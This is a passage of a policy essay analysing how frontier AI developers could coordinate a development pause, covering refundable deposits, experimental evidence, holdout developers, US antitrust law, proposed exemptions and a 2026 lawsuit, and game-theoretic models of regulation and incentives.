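A deposit deters cheating only if the expected loss from forfeiting it is at least as large as the gain from cheating. Suppose a decisive lead adds 5 to the payoff for racing alone, raising it to 13. A developer then gains 7 by cheating while its rival complies, so with an 80% chance of detection the deposit must be at least 8.75. That is more than the payoff of 6 from mutual restraint. A developer that expected to win the race permanently might not care about losing the deposit, because it would expect to be the richest company in the world by then.

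A deposit of shares would grow with the prize. If the payoffs were entirely financial, a developer would have to deposit about 31% of its equity in the original example and 67% with the larger prize. It would get the shares back if it complied, but investors would be unlikely to approve a deposit of either size.

A poorly funded developer has the opposite difficulty. If it can deposit only 1, its expected penalty is 0.8, well below the gain of 2 from cheating. Gerber and Wichardt show that a party with a budget e cannot promise more than e/(2a − b), because the budget has to cover both its deposit and its contribution. The party whose contribution of 10 returns 4 needs a budget of at least 16. With a budget of 8, it could promise only 5.

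They propose dividing the work into instalments. The institution would return deposits after each one, so that the same money could secure the next. Suppose cheating for a year gains a developer 2, spread evenly over the four quarters. Each quarter's gain is 0.5, and a deposit of about 0.63 would cover it. But this requires evaluators to finish checking one quarter before the next begins, which is faster than Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI. It also fails if a developer can make a decisive breakthrough in a single quarter, because the gain then isn't spread evenly.

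Tying up money has a cost even for a rich company that complies. If a developer could earn 20% a year on its capital and the escrow account pays 4%, it loses 16% of the deposit each year. A deposit of 3.75 therefore costs it 0.6 a year, which lowers the payoff of mutual restraint from 6 to 5.4. The contract is still well worth signing in the example. Some of this cost may also serve the contract's purpose, since the developer cannot spend the deposit on chips.

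### Experiments with deposits

*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested a similar mechanism in the laboratory. Participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before they chose their contributions. The agreement took effect if enough of them joined, and members who complied got their deposits back.

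In a later experiment, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) found that refundable deposits could increase contributions to a public good, even when participants were unsure how much the good would benefit them. This is encouraging for AI, where developers disagree about how much a pause would improve safety. More surprisingly, deposits helped even when they were too small to make cheating unprofitable. Cherry and McEvoy interpret the deposits as a coordination device.

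The result suggests that a deposit of 1 might help in the two-developer example, although in theory both developers would still race. Paying the deposit shows that a developer is serious, which could raise its rival's confidence. Relying on this would be a mistake, because a developer that truly values racing alone at 8 and mutual restraint at 6 still gains by cheating, and it expects to get more from cheating as its trust in its rival grows.

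Experiments on enforcement suggest that making members pay for it can backfire. McEvoy (2008) let members of a coalition break their commitments and required them to finance their own enforcement. Contributions to the public good fell, partly because the coalition needed more members to be stable and partly because many members cheated. When McEvoy required every participant to join before a coalition could form, average contributions rose significantly. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* suggests that penalties for cheating improve compliance only when there are also penalties for staying out. A deposit provides only the first kind of penalty, because a developer that never signs has nothing to forfeit.

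### The developer outside the contract

The threshold determines how easily developers that refuse to sign can prevent the contract from taking effect. Suppose each of five developers independently has an 80% chance of signing. A contract that requires all five signatures has a 33% chance of taking effect. The chance rises to 74% if it requires at least four, and to 94% if it requires at least three.

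A lower threshold also gives developers a reason not to sign. If the contract needs all five developers, any refusal prevents the pause, but if it needs only four, a developer that expects the other four to sign can stay out and race while they pause. The 80% would then fall. Tabarrok finds that, even with a bonus, exactly as many parties sign as the threshold requires, and the rest benefit without signing. Signing is a dominant strategy only if the contract needs every party to sign.

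But requiring everybody to take part gives each developer a veto. A developer that dislikes the idea can block it, and one that likes it can pretend not to and demand payment. Property developers face the same problem when they need several adjoining plots and the last owner holds out for more. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas imitated this problem in an experiment where owners decided whether to sell. Enough owners had to accept for a sale to happen, and those who refused could earn more. According to Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), a refund bonus raised the number of sales by 35% in the second half of the sessions, and groups reached that threshold nearly twice as often.

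This is probably the most relevant experimental evidence for a pause with a threshold below unanimity, though a holdout in AI can do more harm. In the experiment, an owner who refuses to sell does not stop the others from completing their deal or make it worthless to them, but a developer outside a pause could overtake the signatories. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown might make everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

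One response is to reserve some benefits for signatories. Tabarrok shows that signing is dominant at any threshold if outsiders get none of the public good. Nobody can exclude outsiders from the safety a pause produces, but a contract could be tied to other advantages. Askell and colleagues suggested early access to the newest computing hardware as an incentive, and this would work if suppliers offered it only to signatories. The access would have to be worth at least 2 to offset the difference between 8 and 6.

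The contract's requirements could also increase as more developers join. A short delay before new models assist with research might take effect once three developers sign, while a full pause might need all five. Early signatories would then risk little if the last developers refused, and each further signature would still achieve something. An exit clause could protect signatories if an outsider came close to overtaking them. But they would need to know what the outsider was doing, and it would have no obligation to let their evaluators in.

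China is the outsider that American politicians worry about most. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Anthropic's condition that developers in several countries take part would answer this concern, but it would make the threshold much higher. Companies could hardly meet it without their governments, so a contract limited to American developers might have to start with the restraint they would accept regardless of what China did.

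### Disputes and courts

Parties often disagree about what a contract requires after circumstances change. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* mentions a company that rented neon signs before wartime lighting restrictions made them useless at night. AI progress could similarly defeat a contract's purpose, for instance if automated research made a limit on training compute almost irrelevant.

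O'Keefe explains that contracts leave gaps because negotiation is expensive, people cannot foresee everything, and nobody knows exactly how a court will interpret the wording. Advanced AI makes this worse, since the parties may not know what the possible outcomes are. He mainly recommends letting somebody decide certain questions later, within limits the parties set in advance. The parties could write a general standard instead of a precise rule, agree to renegotiate after certain events, or submit disputes to an expert, a standing board or an arbitrator.

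For a pause, the parties could combine precise duties with a broader standard. A limit on the rate of progress is harder to judge than a ban on starting a named training run before January, as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace at Anthropic shows. The parties could let a panel of experts decide whether progress had been too fast, but allow it only to order a slowdown. Developers would forfeit their deposits only for breaching the precise duties. They would then be less afraid of losing a large deposit over a disputed estimate, but could more easily avoid the penalty by racing in ways that the precise duties didn't cover.

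The contract should also state which changes release a developer from its obligations. O'Keefe describes legal doctrines that can excuse a party when circumstances change dramatically. A developer that wanted to leave might see rapid AI progress as such a change, even though that progress was the reason for the contract.

McEvoy argues in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* that a penalty must be large enough to deter and credible enough that people expect it to be imposed. A penalty large enough to deter may not be credible, because a court may refuse to enforce it. American courts generally enforce a sum agreed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm from a breach, but not if its purpose is to punish. The deposit needed to deter cheating depends on the cheat's gain and the chance of detection, not on the harm the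 breach causes.

The conflict is mild in the two-developer example. A developer that complies while its rival cheats gets 0 instead of 6, a loss larger than either the 2.5 or the 3.75 deposit. Lawyers could defend those deposits as compensation, particularly if the money went to the injured developer. The deposit of 8.75 needed against a decisive prize would be harder to justify, and so would any payment to charity. Actual harm would be very difficult to estimate, which might help the parties, since that is a common reason for agreeing on a sum in advance.

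With escrow, a developer that breaks the contract must also sue to get its money back, whereas otherwise the injured developer must sue for payment and wait. A judge could still order a refund. Neither arrangement would help if the contract were unlawful. Felstead warns that the features that would make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement between competitors that antitrust law may forbid.

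## Competition law and antitrust safe harbours

Suppose the two players in the example are shops instead of AI developers, and that restraint means keeping prices high. The payoffs could be the same. Both shops would earn more by keeping prices high together, but each would be tempted to undercut the other. Customers benefit from this prisoner's dilemma, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from escaping it. A judge looking at a joint pause in AI development therefore has to decide whether it protects the public or exploits it, and cannot tell from the developers' incentives alone.

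### Why a joint pause may be unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court has long limited the ban to unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide markets, rig bids or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means the companies get no chance to justify them.

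A joint pause looks like a restriction of output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. How a court classifies the pause could decide the case. Holland & Knight doubt that any safety argument would save an agreement that the court considered a "naked" restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict production.

Developers would have some arguments for the rule of reason. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts sometimes avoid automatic condemnation when they have little experience of a type of arrangement, or when competitors must cooperate for the product to exist at all. The Supreme Court applied the second reason to college sport in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), since teams cannot play one another without agreeing on rules. A pause triggered by a dangerous test result would be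 unfamiliar to the courts. But developers can sell AI models without agreeing to slow down, so the comparison with sport is weak. The NCAA also lost its case even under the rule of reason.

A pause could fail the same way under *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, and the society argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not defend their ban by saying that competition was dangerous. The usual argument for pacing AI, that competition makes its development dangerous, is very similar.

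Developers could reply that the engineers banned bidding on every project, however safe, whereas a pause would respond to a specific danger. Felstead adds that the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction, so a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause. He doesn't think a company's lawyers could rely on this. Customers who win an antitrust case recover three times their losses, state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not, and a company may spend years in court before it wins.

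### How the design changes the risk

A Section 1 case requires an agreement, so developers face more antitrust risk the more closely they bind themselves to one another. Felstead applies this to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing, in which developers pause together after one developer's model fails a safety test.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
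| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything | A rival can still race alone for the payoff of 8 |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test stops another's work | Depends on the penalties in the auditor's contracts |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement with one another | High, because competitors directly agree to restrict supply | A large enough penalty removes the gain from racing |
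| A law requires the pause | None for obeying the law | Depends on the penalties in the law |

Antitrust law leaves room for developers to pause independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that companies do not break Section 1 merely by watching one another and behaving alike. A developer could therefore hold back as long as its rival did and race if the rival raced, which is how repeated play can sustain restraint without a contract. Discussing that restraint is more difficult legally, because a public offer to slow down if others do the same, such as Anthropic's in June, is closer to opening a negotiation than to silently deciding to wait.

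The shared auditor is meant to let competing developers coordinate without a contract between them. But a court could still treat their separate contracts with the auditor as an agreement between competitors, since each developer signs knowing that the auditor will stop its rivals too. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests that leave no room for discretion would help developers argue for the rule of reason.

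OpenAI's charter has contained a less formal promise of this kind. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but assisting the project would require the other company's consent, and the charter anticipates case-by-case agreements. Felstead therefore thinks the clause might break the law if OpenAI ever used it, but for now it is too vague to restrain anybody.

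Amodei's three steps also differ in legal risk. Holland & Knight point out that a developer can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with its competitors. Shared limits on computing power, training runs or the use of AI to improve AI are much riskier, because they restrict how rivals develop their products. Evaluators could also create antitrust risk if they told one developer about another's unreleased models or release dates, since sharing such plans can make collusion easier. Announcing only whether a developer complied would reduce this risk and protect trade secrets.

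Felstead's warning that an effective pause creates evidence that can be used against it applies to nearly every term of the contract. A binding commitment shows that competitors agreed, duties to notify one another show that they communicated, and the verification terms state what each promised not to do. In the previous section's example, a deposit above 3.75 made compliance the dominant choice. In court, that deposit would show that competitors had agreed to forfeit money for developing too quickly. Developers with careful lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague statements of support, which are harder to prosecute but do little to change a rival's payoffs.

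### Protection under existing law

Existing law protects joint research and exchanges of information much better than it protects a joint pause.

| Measure | What it offers | Does it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research, with lower damages | Probably not |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current intentions about a specific plan | It can, but the letter binds nobody |
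| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Reassurance about sharing technical information on threats | No |
| New guidelines on cooperation between competitors | An explanation of how federal agencies would judge it | Possibly, if the agencies issue them |
| Schiff–Banks bill | An exemption for sharing information and for agreements to delay or limit AI | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| A legal duty to pause | No need for developers to agree | Yes, if Congress passes one |

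Under the research act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. Participants that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple the loss, and they may recover their legal costs if they win. The act covers model testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead expects it to protect joint safety tests. But it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, and it may not cover informal cooperation because it protects people making or carrying out a contract.

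In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased models. If so, legal uncertainty hindered safety work, though the companies could also have been protecting trade secrets. He proposes amending the research act to allow restrictions on output that address a specific danger, if they are temporary, transparent and open to review.

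A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review of a particular plan. The department may say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. Even a favourable answer doesn't stop it from changing its mind or prevent customers and states from suing. When Felstead wrote his 2025 paper, no frontier developer appeared to have requested one of these reviews. He thought one reason might be that a refusal to answer would leave a developer more exposed than before.

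In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave companies broad reassurance that they could share technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, without much antitrust risk. Congress made this a statutory exemption the following year. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the statement is a useful model for sharing information about weaknesses in AI systems, but not for discussing release dates or the pace of development, which concern what companies will sell and when.

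The two agencies once had general guidelines too, issued in 2000. These included "safety zones", for example where the participants together held no more than 20% of a market, or where at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. A pause among all the frontier developers would fail both tests. A more complete pause would do more to stop the race, but it would also leave less competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing them, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection of AI safety work.

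New guidelines would only state how the agencies intend to use their discretion. Courts might find them persuasive, but a consumer could still sue. Semi-official encouragement offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The signatories of the White House Accord therefore cannot rely on the president's invitation to protect whatever they decide at their meetings.

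Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might go further. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a subject for future research. Using it for a pause would require at least a president who wanted one, and according to Baker Botts, the current administration has preferred what Trump called "tremendous self-policing".

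### The proposed exemptions

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have proposed much stronger protection in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. An earlier May 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute covered only exchanges of information and assistance. Their bill also covers agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI.

Developers could use the safe harbour against several dangers, including AI that helps people build weapons, escapes human control or disrupts critical infrastructure. It would also cover AI that improves itself in a way that makes these dangers substantially more likely. Before starting a joint pause, developers would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need approval.

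If sued, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the danger, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving another purpose. This could be difficult because a pause also saves each developer money and protects it from being overtaken, and a plaintiff could argue that these benefits were part of the purpose. Even a developer that wins may have to hand over years of internal messages.

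The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a pause by showing that it was likely to increase overall security risks. The bill's list of risks includes dangerous AI development by China and other hostile states, so an attorney general who opposed pausing could argue that any delay would help China. The bill therefore gives the executive a good chance of ending agreements it dislikes.

The bill's safeguards have some surprising gaps. It sets no time limit, requires no independent evaluator, and keeps the developers' notices secret from the public. Smaller competitors would be well placed to notice if safety was an excuse to limit competition, but they might not learn what the leading companies had agreed. The developers could fix some of this by publishing their terms, but the bill does not require it.

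Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), they had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in 2026, before further negotiations. The attempt had not produced a law by mid-September.

Felstead considers a statutory duty the cleanest solution, because if Congress ordered developers to stop when their models reached a dangerous level of capability, they would not need to agree with each other to do so. He also considers it the least likely solution in the near term. By late November, several bipartisan bills contained mandatory safety requirements, including ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law (Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

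### What legal protection is worth

The example can show how legal risk affects a developer's decision to sign. The legal figures, like the payoffs, are invented. Suppose a pause costs each developer's customers 1.5, in the same units as the payoffs. A developer that loses in court must pay three times that, or 4.5, unless the law limits damages to the actual loss. Assume it owes damages even if it later breaks the agreement, because it had already joined the conspiracy.

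| Legal treatment | Chance of losing | Expected cost | Mutual restraint | Racing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic illegality | 80% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Rule of reason, triple damages | 40% | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Rule of reason, actual damages | 40% | 0.6 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Exemption that the developer must prove it qualifies for | 10% | 0.45 | 5.55 | 7.55 |
| Complete immunity | 0% | 0 | 6 | 8 |

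Without an agreement, both developers race and each get a payoff of 3. If the agreement is automatically illegal, they are better off not signing even if they fully trust each other, because restraint yields only 2.4. Judging the agreement under the rule of reason instead is enough to make signing worthwhile, and lower damages add another 1.2. A complete exemption adds less after that, though it would also protect the developers against a court order ending the pause, a benefit these figures leave out.

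The last two columns differ by 2 in every row, even with complete immunity. Legal protection can make an agreement worth signing, but the parties still need a penalty or deposit to give them a reason to keep it. An antitrust exemption restores the 6 assumed throughout the example but does not raise it to 8.

Without an exemption, antitrust enforcement could make cheating on a pause even more attractive. Competition authorities often reduce or cancel the punishment for the first company to report a cartel, to make cartel members distrust one another. A developer could join an unlawful pause, race in secret, and then report the agreement to escape the fine. Partners that kept to the pause would have fallen behind and would still face the fine.

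### The dispute of 2026

The Justice Department warned the AI industry before anybody announced a joint slowdown. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its Antitrust Division, said he wanted the United States to be an AI giant but also wanted companies to avoid unlawful collaboration and information-sharing (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between developers or at least enable them to talk. He wrote that it would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as reported in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Such a waiver may protect developers less than the term suggests, because the agencies can promise not to sue but cannot give up the rights of consumers or states to do so. Congress would have to act if developers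 wanted protection from all antitrust suits.

OpenAI was less cautious. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on 18 September and want to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this reduced the value of their subscriptions. They seek triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

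*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' support as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver to show that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait to show intent. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*). The plaintiffs take this statement as a sign that coordination began earlier, but it is also a good description of why each company keeps racing.

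The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are false. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). American courts generally protect joint lobbying, so developers can campaign together for a law requiring all of them to slow down, even if they are not allowed to agree to it privately.

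The claim has two weaknesses. First, public support for an essay is not clearly an agreement, particularly when the essay proposed no limit on the rate of progress for anyone to accept. Second, the plaintiffs must show that the companies' products improved more slowly as a result. METR found that progress at Anthropic was still accelerating in October, which would help the company in court.

The lawsuit could still weaken voluntary cooperation before a judge decides anything. The companies' best defence against damages may be that they promised one another nothing. But a pledge raises confidence only if others believe it is a commitment, so hearing this defence could persuade rivals to keep racing.

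Current and former officials mostly doubt that developers need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq quotes FTC Chair Ferguson as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep competitors out. He also doubted the sincerity of companies asking for both (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products.

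Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Antitrust Division, thought existing law could allow companies to cooperate on safety. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern, and the department was considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under the previous administration, said companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practising lawyer, also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

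Under these reassurances, developers can probably share a dangerous test result or examine each other's models. None of these officials said that competitors may agree to limit their pace of development, which is what matters for a race. By early October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This request goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations, and the administration's hostility to it does not imply opposition to joint safety research.

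### The case against an exemption

Competitors have used technical cooperation to hide a cartel before. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over diesel emissions between 2009 and 2014. The carmakers had technology that could clean exhaust gases beyond the legal standard. At technical meetings they agreed on the size of the tanks that held the cleaning fluid, and assured one another that none would clean the exhaust more than the law required. Customers lost the chance to buy a cleaner car, and everyone else was exposed to more pollution. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it reported the cartel.

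AI developers could do something similar by agreeing on a safety standard and privately understanding that nobody would exceed it, which would spare them from competing on safety. Supporters of an exemption want almost the reverse, but an outsider might find the two hard to tell apart because both involve engineers from rival companies discussing technical limits. A sensible exemption would protect agreements on a minimum level of safety and leave every developer free to exceed it. The Commission made this kind of distinction when it told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank.

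The carmakers' case also matters to American developers because they sell in Europe, where European competition law applies to them. An exemption passed by Congress would therefore cover only part of a worldwide pause.

Critics also worry that a pause would entrench the leading companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". If smaller companies can keep working, a pause gives them time to catch up, which is bad for the leaders and possibly for safety. But a pause protects the leaders if they persuade the government to restrict everyone else, or chip suppliers to favour companies that have joined. Ferguson's objection to combining regulation with an exemption is strongest in the second case.

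The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that developers using an antitrust exemption should, in return, have to release capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, with weights that anyone can download and adapt. This would give smaller companies something to build on. But the proposal was designed for cooperation against security threats and theft. It fits a pause less well because outsiders could use the released models to continue the work that the leaders had agreed to stop.

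Antitrust specialists seem wary of leaving the matter to Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a politically varied panel how the law should treat competitors that coordinate to slow AI. Most panelists opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, perhaps through quick responses to business review requests. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that agencies would have to balance competition against safety, which they are not trained to do and which the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid.

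That last objection is a good reason for Congress to decide, although the panellist drew the opposite conclusion and preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily. If the public interest requires less competition for a time, elected legislators have a better claim to decide that than companies or agencies do. The panel's preference for guidance makes sense for joint testing, where the rule of reason probably suffices. But guidance cannot permit a pause that the courts consider illegal, so an enforceable pause that relied on it would be open to legal challenge.

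### Whether law or incentive is the tighter constraint

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private contract with real penalties, but it is harder to blame for the other steps developers have not taken. Any developer may set its own limit on the pace of development, publish it and let evaluators check it. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pauses show that companies can slow down without an exemption. An exemption would not win over Zuckerberg either, whose objection to a coordinated slowdown was not a legal one.

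However, the absence of a contract is ambiguous evidence. Developers may have refused to sign because they gain more from racing, or because their lawyers would not let them write a penalty into one. A company that does not intend to slow down can also use antitrust law as an excuse.

The developers could help outsiders tell these explanations apart by drafting an agreement with a definite limit, an evaluator and a penalty, and submitting it for a business review. Woodward has already offered them a meeting. A request would carry some risk, since the department might refuse to answer, but it would burden the companies far less than a pause and would show which of them were willing to be bound. If the department rejected a detailed draft that several developers had accepted, the law would clearly be the obstacle. Rivals would learn much less from a request for a broad exemption that didn't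 name the limit the developers would accept.

Present evidence suggests that incentives are a bigger obstacle to coordination than antitrust risk. Without that risk, developers would still gain the same 2 by cheating, and nothing they have said indicates that they have agreed on how to remove that gain. But antitrust law makes the gain harder to remove because it discourages deposits and penalties that would change their incentives. Congress could permit those penalties or impose its own, but only its own would bind a developer that refused to sign an agreement.

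## Regulation that binds every developer

A law binds even the developers that would refuse to sign a contract. Meta would have to obey a statutory limit on the pace of development even though Zuckerberg rejected a voluntary one. Because the developers would not need to agree with one another, the limit would raise no antitrust problem and none of them could hold out for better terms.

A law can also remove a developer's fear of being the only one to hold back. In the two-developer example, whose numbers are illustrative, an expected penalty above 3 on all racing makes restraint A's best choice whatever B does, and A can see that B faces the same penalty. A contract does this only once enough developers have signed. A law needs the consent of legislators rather than developers, and legislators may reject it or weaken the rules.

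*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that start with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and want to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, each devotes half its computing power to making models more capable, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If the rule can delay them by no more than 12 months, the chance is still 47%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from another group's scenario, so the comparison between racing and a common rule matters more than either number.

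The gap is so large because a racing developer needs a much larger safety gain to accept a month's delay. Together, the three developers would accept another month if it reduced the total danger accumulated over the race by 0.25%, which is the monthly cost of waiting for their profits. A developer acting alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the required reduction to 0.75%. The risk of losing the prize to a rival adds 7.5 percentage points, so the developer slows down only if a month's delay reduces the danger by about 8.3%, 33 times as much. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and they may speed up if the prize is smaller.

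### What each kind of rule changes

| Rule | What it does | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Makes developers publish risk assessments or report incidents | Changes no payoff directly, but raises confidence and makes breaches easier to detect |
| Mandatory audit | Makes developers let an outsider check their claims | The same, with less reliance on their honesty |
| Licence | Requires permission to train or release a model | Removes the option to race for anyone without permission |
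| Waiting period | Delays the use of a new model in building the next | Lowers the 8 and the 3 by shrinking the gain from speed |
| Power to block training | Lets an agency stop a dangerous project | Removes the 8 and the 3 if the agency acts in time |
| Fine | Makes a developer pay after a breach | Lowers the 8 and the 3 by the expected penalty |
| Subsidy or cheaper compute | Rewards safer developers | Raises the 6 and the 0, provided that racers get nothing |

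Disclosure is the mildest of these rules, and how much it can achieve depends on the danger. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. If the danger is low enough, the firms cannot sustain joint pacing however short the delay. At intermediate levels of danger they can sustain it if the delay is short enough, and if the danger is high enough they can sustain it with any delay. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they release anything. A legal duty could supply that commitment, but it would have to begin before a model goes on sale.

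A rule that requires more safety work without limiting speed may reduce risk less than expected. In Gan's model, a law that makes every developer use 25% of its compute for safety, up from 5%, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The developers undo part of the benefit by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. That leaves no compute for serving customers, but the developers lose nothing by this because the model ignores revenue earned during the race. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably offset less of the benefit.

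### Punishing unsafe developers or rewarding safe ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares punishments and rewards in the same kind of race as the later model of voluntary pledges. In both models, s is an unsafe developer's speed relative to a safe one's, and r is the risk that an unsafe winner loses everything. When s = 1.5, both models have a dilemma zone from r = 33% to r = 78%, where both developers would do better if both played safe, but unsafe play spreads. Below that range, both do better if both play unsafe, and above it, safe play spreads without help.

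The model adds two kinds of safe developer. A punisher slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, and a rewarder speeds up any rival that was safe. Both give up some of their own speed to do so. The table shows the risk above which each kind tends to displace unsafe developers when s = 1.5, calculated from the model's conditions for a large prize and a race of 100 steps.

| Incentive | Risk above which it tends to displace unsafe play |
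|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Punishment that slows each side by 1.125 | 56% |
| Punishment that stops both sides | 33% |
| Reward that adds as much speed as it costs | 78% |
| Reward that adds 3 to the rival's speed and costs 1.5 | 44% |

Punishment works even when it hurts the punisher as much as the offender, because an unsafe developer that has stopped never reaches the prize. A reward has to add more speed than it costs. If it adds g and costs c, it displaces unsafe play when

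r > 1 − (1 + g − c)/(3s).

Rewarders also remain rare because safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do better. Rewarders still help, since they can displace unsafe developers before other safe developers displace the rewarders. In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe play at least as much as rewards do. The exception is a reward that slows the giver a lot but speeds up the rival by much more, like the one in the last row.

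When the risk is below 33%, punishment that is effective and burdens the punisher little can lower welfare by suppressing unsafe play, but rewards don't have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk is unknown and punishment once it is clearly high. However, this model, like the later one, leaves out harm to the public. Including that harm would leave fewer cases where punishment is a mistake.

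Punishment in the model comes from rivals, who might report misconduct or refuse to share knowledge, and not from government fines. But Han and colleagues also considered a version relevant to fines, in which unsafe developers might be caught in any round and lose that round's earnings. Their results still held, because in a short race for a large prize, only speed and the risk of disaster matter. This suggests that a regulator would achieve more by taking away a developer's lead than by taking some of its current revenue.

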